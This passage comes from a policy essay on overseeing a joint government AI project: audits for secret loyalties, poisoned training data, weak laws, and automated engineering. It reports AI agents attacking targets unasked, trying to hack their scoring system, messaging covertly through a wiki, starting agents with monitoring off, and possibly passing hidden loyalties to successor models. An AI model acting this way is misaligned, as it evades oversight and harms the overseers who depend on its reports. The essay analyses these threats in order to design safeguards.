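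This is a serious objection, but auditors don't have to use the project's own AI systems. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that secret loyalties in different companies' models are unlikely to match, so the models can check one another. Anthropic and OpenAI set a precedent for such checks in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal tests on the other's public models.

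Auditors can also compare a model with models built elsewhere. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compared the internal activity of two models with that of a panel of others, and exposed three planted objectives in each of the two, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert. No model on the panel shared these objectives. If every model on the panel came from the same compromised project, a hidden loyalty could look normal.

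If a single project led the field, the only models auditors could get from outside it would be older or weaker. It isn't clear how well these would work. AuditBench didn't test this, because its investigator model was newer and probably more capable than the models it investigated. Governments that wanted a reliable outside check might have to pay a second developer to stay fairly close to the leader, which would be very expensive and would partly defeat the purpose of having a single project.

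Preserving records is much cheaper. If the governments kept every major version of the model and its training data out of the staff's reach, auditors could re-examine them as better tools became available. An engineer thinking of hiding a loyalty in the model would have to worry about tools developed over the next ten years as well as today's. This might deter somebody who planned to keep working in the field, but would do less to deter a faction that expected to need the loyalty only once, and soon.

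Outside experts could also try to reproduce the model, but few could afford to repeat the whole training, and a cheaper run might miss the problem. If 250 malicious documents were spread evenly through the training data, a team that could train on only 1% of it would expect to include two or three of them, which might be too few to affect its model.

The objection therefore seems partly right. Outsiders could find many problems in a sole project's models, but they probably couldn't give the governments much confidence that nothing was hidden. The governments would have to rely more on preventing tampering with the training, for example by requiring people from different teams to approve each change to the data, and by recording those changes where the staff can't edit them.

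### What the law requires

In late 2026 the main legal duties concerned planning and reporting more than searching models for hidden loyalties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical texts, according to Delaney and colleagues. Both laws require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and to report on those risks regularly. The companies write these plans and reports themselves. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plans, so a company that said little about tampering by its own staff could probably still comply.

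California also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these narrowly. The attack on Hugging Face didn't trigger the requirement, and a secret loyalty that hadn't yet hurt anybody might not trigger it either.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit about insiders. It binds only the companies that sign it, which must protect against insider threats and describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office. But protecting a model from insiders is different from having someone check whether an insider has already changed it.

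The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 includes internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The internal controls could cover tampering by staff, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that dropped them would break no law.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

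A company that hires its own auditor can replace one who asks awkward questions. Embedded evaluators who take no fee avoid part of this problem, but they still depend on the company for access. In a joint project, the governments should choose and pay the auditors, and the contractor should have no say in renewing their appointment. Auditors should also agree not to work for the contractor for a few years afterwards. That restriction might put off some of the best candidates, because few other employers need their skills.

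Independent auditors may still be bad at finding hidden loyalties, and ministers would have trouble telling. The governments could test the auditors the way researchers test auditing tools, by occasionally giving them a set of models, some with a harmless hidden objective and some with none, without saying which. The governments would then know how often the auditors found a real objective and how often they raised a false alarm. Someone other than the operating staff would have to prepare the test models, because an engineer who knew what the auditors had missed would also know where to hide something.

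## What changes when AI systems do the engineers' work

Rotation, compulsory leave and mixed-nationality teams are ways of managing human engineers, so they would matter less if AI systems did most of the engineering and only a few people remained to instruct them.

### How much engineering AI does

By November 2026, AI was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its software, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. When Claude leads a task, it does most of the work from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result. In November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour.

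The companies themselves measure how much of the engineers' work AI does, each in its own way, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to who is in control, since an engineer who decides what to build may still be in charge even if AI writes every line. Pistillo and colleagues found that people still set the general direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

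The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. Employees thought the best internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered these estimates very weak evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and mostly used AI as an assistant.

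Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing the details could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has doubled the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI still couldn't build its own successors without people but might soon be able to (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Companies therefore still need their engineers, but MacAskill's draft treaty could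 last until 2045, and its founders should expect this to change long before then.

### Smaller factions

A faction needs people to do its work, and any of them might report it. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of telling the governments. If it takes ten people to write, test and install a hidden change to the approval check, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will tell. If AI does most of the work and two people are enough, the chance falls to 19%.

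A smaller staff would also be less likely to include anyone disloyal, and the governments could vet its members much more thoroughly. But each disloyal engineer could do more harm, with fewer colleagues to notice. Other engineers traced Davis Lu's sabotage at Eaton, and a mostly automated company might have few engineers who could do the same.

Automation can also weaken separation of duties without anyone changing the rules. If one engineer instructs both the AI that writes an update and the AI that reviews it, the records will list two steps even though one person controlled both. The governments should therefore count the people who controlled an update, however many AI agents worked on it.

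Human checks also become more tempting to remove as AI speeds up the rest of the work. If an update takes ten days to write and two days to review, the review takes about 17% of the total time. If AI cuts the writing to half a day, the same review takes 80%. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is already spent waiting for people.

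Safety staff at Anthropic already read very little of what its AI agents do. AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that those 50 are at most 0.0001% of the activity. Engineers may also check the work of agents they supervise, but a faction would come from among those same engineers.

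### Power for those who give the instructions

A staff veto works only while the governments need the staff. If AI workers could load a model or repair the approval check, the governments might need only days to replace engineers who refused to work. However, the contractor's managers would probably instruct the AI workers, so they would gain much of the power the engineers lost. The governments would gain that power only if they had the right to instruct AI workers themselves and employed people who knew what instructions to give.

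Weber observed that a bureaucracy will work for anybody who gains control of it, and this could be even more true of AI workers. Forethought imagines a company that trains AI to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but the company leaves them out after managers argue that they would hurt productivity. Nobody needs to be planning a coup when the company makes this decision, but the AI will then carry out unethical orders that the law doesn't forbid, possibly including an order to put a secret loyalty into the next model.

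Companies will have their most advanced models before anyone else does. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warn that this could let power build up undetected, and recommend strict rules on who may use these models internally and under what conditions. In a joint project, the governments could together approve everyone who may instruct the AI workers assigned to the authorization machinery, and log those instructions in a record the contractor can't edit. They should also hold their own copy of the AI workers' model. Otherwise its supplier could stop repairs by cutting off access, which would give the supplier the veto that the engineers had.

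### Loyalties that pass to new models

An AI worker with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the models it helps build, by choosing their training data or influencing which answers the training rewards. It could also sabotage the tests meant to catch the problem. Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar danger, a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits unwanted aims from its predecessor and is more capable of acting on them. Those aims could begin as an accident of training, whereas somebody would have to insert a secret loyalty, though only once, because each model could pass it to the next.

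It isn't clear how reliably a loyalty would survive several generations, and each generation gives auditors another chance to find it. If each audit had an independent 22% chance of success, which is the rate for the hardest models in AuditBench, a loyalty would have about a 29% chance of escaping detection in five audits. But the audits wouldn't be independent if every generation hid the loyalty in the same way.

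Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. He proposed the delay to slow self-improvement, but it would also give auditors time to examine a model before it could influence its successors. Two weeks seems short for an audit, and Anthropic sets the rule for itself. In a joint project, the delay could last until the governments' auditors had finished.

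### Whether AI workers could be a faction

OpenAI's agents have already coordinated without approval. Their attack on Hugging Face in July began during a test. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei wrote that a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system scoring their performance. Pistillo and colleagues cite a Fortune report that OpenAI's agents secretly used a German wiki as a message board. Governments therefore shouldn't assume that AI agents will remain separate just because their designers intended them to, especially if two agents are meant to check each other independently.

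During the attack, these agents met the definition of a faction, because they were coordinating for an end that nobody had approved. But this is weak evidence that they shared a lasting aim. If they were all being scored on the same test, they had the same reason to attack the scoring system, and that reason would presumably disappear when the test ended. It would be much more worrying if agents on unrelated tasks spent weeks protecting one another from discovery.

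Even so, a brief attack could do serious harm, and the governments might struggle to stop it in time. Pistillo and colleagues describe another incident at OpenAI in which an AI monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it still took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI's agents have also started other agents with monitoring switched off. Stopping an agent is easier than dismissing an engineer, but replacing the agent with another copy of the same model may not change much.

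### An AI reviewer for each government

AI could also help the governments supervise the engineers. Each government could have an AI reviewer that compared every update with the previous version and explained the differences to ministers. In the earlier example of five boards that study proposals separately, the staff made just over half of the decisions. If AI cut the effort of studying a proposal to a tenth, the staff's share would fall to about 14%, even though each board would still leave some of the work to the others.

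Having several governments check the system with their own AI reviewers would work much less well if the reviewers shared a flaw. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a hidden exception in the approval check. If five governments use copies of the same model and the copies make the same mistakes, all five will miss it 20% of the time. If they use five models whose mistakes are independent, all five will miss it 0.03% of the time.

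Models from different companies would fall in between. They are unlikely to have the same secret loyalty, but they may well make the same mistakes, because companies use similar data and methods. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they watch, or collude with them. A reviewer should therefore at least come from a different company than the AI that wrote the update. This may be hard to arrange for nine governments, since very few companies make models good enough for the job.

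Ministers might also approve whatever their reviewer recommended. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. This is weaker evidence of the agent's influence if many of them would have chosen that option anyway, but a trusted AI reviewer could clearly do a lot to shape ministers' decisions by how it framed them.

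The governments could check for this by occasionally planting a flaw in an update, or a bad recommendation in a review, and seeing whether anyone notices. American airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted problems. Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has published a comparable test of the people who are supposed to catch what the monitors miss.

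### AI workers that refuse illegal orders

Forethought recommends building AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty. This could replace some of the protection that governments would lose once engineers' refusals no longer mattered. A chief executive who needs five engineers for an outrageous task can keep asking until he finds five who are willing. But if the AI workers are all copies of one model that reliably refuses, asking more of them won't help him.

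But the law permits many harmful orders, and it may not be clear whose law applies. Forethought gives the example of military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. A joint project would be subject to nine national legal systems as well as its treaty, so an order could be legal under US law and still break the treaty. The governments would have to decide in advance which rules take priority.

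The governments would also have to be careful about who wrote the AI workers' rules. If every AI worker follows the same rules, whoever writes them can give or deny the project its whole workforce. A badly written rule could also make every AI worker refuse an urgent repair at once. The governments should therefore approve the rules jointly, as they would approve code, and keep enough human engineers with the practice to do the most urgent work. They would also need to control any version of the model without these rules, since a manager who had one could use it instead.

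### Overseers who can't keep up

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume that the governors and the governed have roughly comparable minds. For example, citizens must be able to follow the reasons for a decision, or at least judge whether an authority has a good record. Rost considers a hypothetical superintelligent AI with limited powers to govern, and assesses this arrangement on legitimacy, accountability, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, resilience, and whether people could correct or shut down the AI.

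He finds structural failures on four of the six. Better institutions might fix two of these, the limits on scope and resilience. He thinks the other two need new political theory. The first is that people couldn't follow the AI's reasons. The second is that even a kind AI would dominate people if it could interfere in their lives as it liked and they couldn't effectively challenge it.

Rost also argues that normally independent checks would weaken together, because they all rely on people's ability to understand what they oversee. For a joint AI project, this seems the most useful part of his argument. A parliament, a court and an auditor may catch different mistakes by a human official. If all three rely on the same AI to explain what a system did, one misleading explanation could make them all miss the same mistake. Giving each of them a different AI would help, but somebody would still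 have to judge which AI was right when they disagreed.

The case Rost considers is much more extreme than the situation in 2026, when governments could still hire people who understood most of what AI workers did. His standard is also demanding, since he considers an arrangement inadequate if it fails any one of the six criteria, though he acknowledges that existing institutions don't fully meet all of them.

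Overseers also don't always need to be as capable as those they oversee, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In 2026 OpenAI used around 10,000 coordinated agents to produce what Pistillo and colleagues call a machine-verified resolution of a famous mathematics problem, the Navier–Stokes problem. They estimate that one person would need at least 3,500 years to read everything the agents wrote, but a program can check a proof of this kind without anyone reading the agents' other output.

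AI workers could supply a proof that the approval check accepts only valid sets of signatures, and each government could verify the proof with a small program written by its own experts. This could work even if the AI workers were far more capable than the experts. The governments couldn't use this method to check whether a new model would serve all nine of them faithfully, because nobody knows how to state that requirement precisely enough to prove it.
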